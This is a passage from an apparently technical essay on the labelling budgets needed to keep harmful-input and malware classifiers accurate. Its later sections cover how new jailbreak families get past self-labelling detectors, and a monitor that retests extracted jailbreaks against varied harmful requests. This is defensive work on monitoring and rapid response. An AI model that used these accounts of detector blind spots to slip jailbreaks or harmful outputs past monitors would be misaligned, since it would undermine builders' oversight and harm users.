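| 1 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| 26 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| 52 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

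The two forecasts for 200 labelled positives a week are identical for the first ten weeks, so a builder who fitted a curve to this period would see no sign that they later diverge. After that, the FNR stops falling at 200 positives a week, and halving it takes 800 a week. If a filter finds one positive in every 20 inputs, that means labelling 16,000 inputs a week instead of 4,000. At ten seconds each, this takes about 44 hours a week instead of 11, for as long as the classifier is in use.

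In general, if r positives arrive each week and stay useful for L weeks, the FNR settles at

a(rL)^(−b).

Halving the settled FNR requires multiplying r or L by 2^(1/b), which is 4 when b is 0.5 and 16 when b is 0.25. Labels may lose value gradually instead of all at once, but their total value still levels off. For example, if each label lost 10% of its remaining value every week, 200 positives a week would again level off at the equivalent of 2,000 new ones. Any floor on the learning curve would add to the settled FNR.

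A builder can estimate L by training several classifiers, each on the same number of positives from a different period, such as the last month or the month before, and testing them on the newest week. If positives from three months ago give a much higher FNR than recent ones, they have lost much of their value for detecting current attacks. They may still be worth keeping in the training set, because attackers can return to old methods once a classifier no longer detects them.

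Chen and colleagues ran malware experiments that provide a partial check on this budget. They retrained detectors with four different numbers of new labels a month, on their main dataset and on a newer one. The table compares average FNRs for their method and for a linear classifier retrained with labels for the apps whose predictions were least certain.

| Labels a month | Their method, 2013–2018 | Linear, 2013–2018 | Their method, 2020–2021 | Linear, 2020–2021 |
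|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 16.9% | 27.7% | 48.8% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 15.4% | 27.4% | 43.1% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 27.7% | 40.3% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 12.9% | 21.5% | 34.7% |

Eight times as many labels a month roughly halved the FNR in the best case and reduced it by about a quarter in the others. The made-up curve would have cut it by almost two thirds. If the relationship were a power law, the exponent would be about 0.3 in the best case and between 0.1 and 0.2 in the others, so a builder who assumed 0.5 would badly underestimate the labels needed. But the detectors had slightly different FPRs, and the label counts include harmless apps as well as malware.

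The results also suggest that recent labels improve detection much more than old ones. Every detector in the 2013–2018 test started with about 30,500 labelled apps from 2012. Adding 400 a month for six years brings the total to about 59,000, compared with about 34,000 for 50 a month. The larger training set was never twice the size of the smaller one, but with the researchers' method it led to about half the misses. Some of the benefit may come from choosing informative apps to label, since neither detector chose its new apps at random.

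### Noticing a new attack

The budget assumes that labelled positives represent current attacks, but nobody can label a new attack before noticing it. Suppose that a new method appears every ten weeks, and that it makes up 20% of harmful inputs and always gets past the classifier until the builder blocks it. If noticing, labelling and retraining take two weeks in total, the unblocked method accounts for 4% of harmful inputs over the ten weeks. The average FNR is then about 8.3% instead of 4.5%.

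Quadrupling the labels to 800 a week would lower this to about 6.1%. Cutting the delay to three days while keeping 200 labels a week would lower it to about 5.3%. In this example, responding faster helps more than quadrupling the labels, and the benefit grows as attackers switch methods more often.

Random review is usually too slow for this. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a method that makes up 20% of the harm appears in 1 of every 50,000 inputs. Someone who reads 10,000 random unflagged inputs a week will take five weeks on average to find the first example. Retraining on a fixed schedule adds to the delay. If the classifier is updated weekly, a label that arrives at a random time waits half a week on average to be used.

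Active learning can be faster, depending on how it selects inputs. The two main detectors that Chen and colleagues compared could each have 200 apps labelled a month. In June 2014, a family of ransomware called Mecor got past both and accounted for 47% of the missed malware that month. Chen and colleagues' own method selected some Mecor apps for labelling straight away, and its F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. The linear classifier never selected any, and its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year.

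A builder can also look for the effects of an attack instead of its wording. Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that checks prompts the language model has answered harmfully. It extracts the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, then tries the jailbreak with ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor flags the prompt. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two unfamiliar families, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-labelling detector. On the ordinary data, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at an FPR of 1%, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months.

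When harm is rare, an FPR of 1% produces far too many false alarms for automatic retraining. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to flag possible new attacks for analysts, who could add confirmed ones to the training data. The analysts would still need a way to decide which flagged prompts to read first, such as grouping those that share a template.

Such a monitor works only after the model has given a harmful answer, so some attackers succeed before the builder can respond. If a single answer could do great harm, blocking the method a few days later might be too late. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response better suited to harms where each success does limited damage, or where attackers need long access to the model. They add that it helps if people try a new jailbreak on minor requests first, because the builder may then notice it before anyone uses it for something dangerous.
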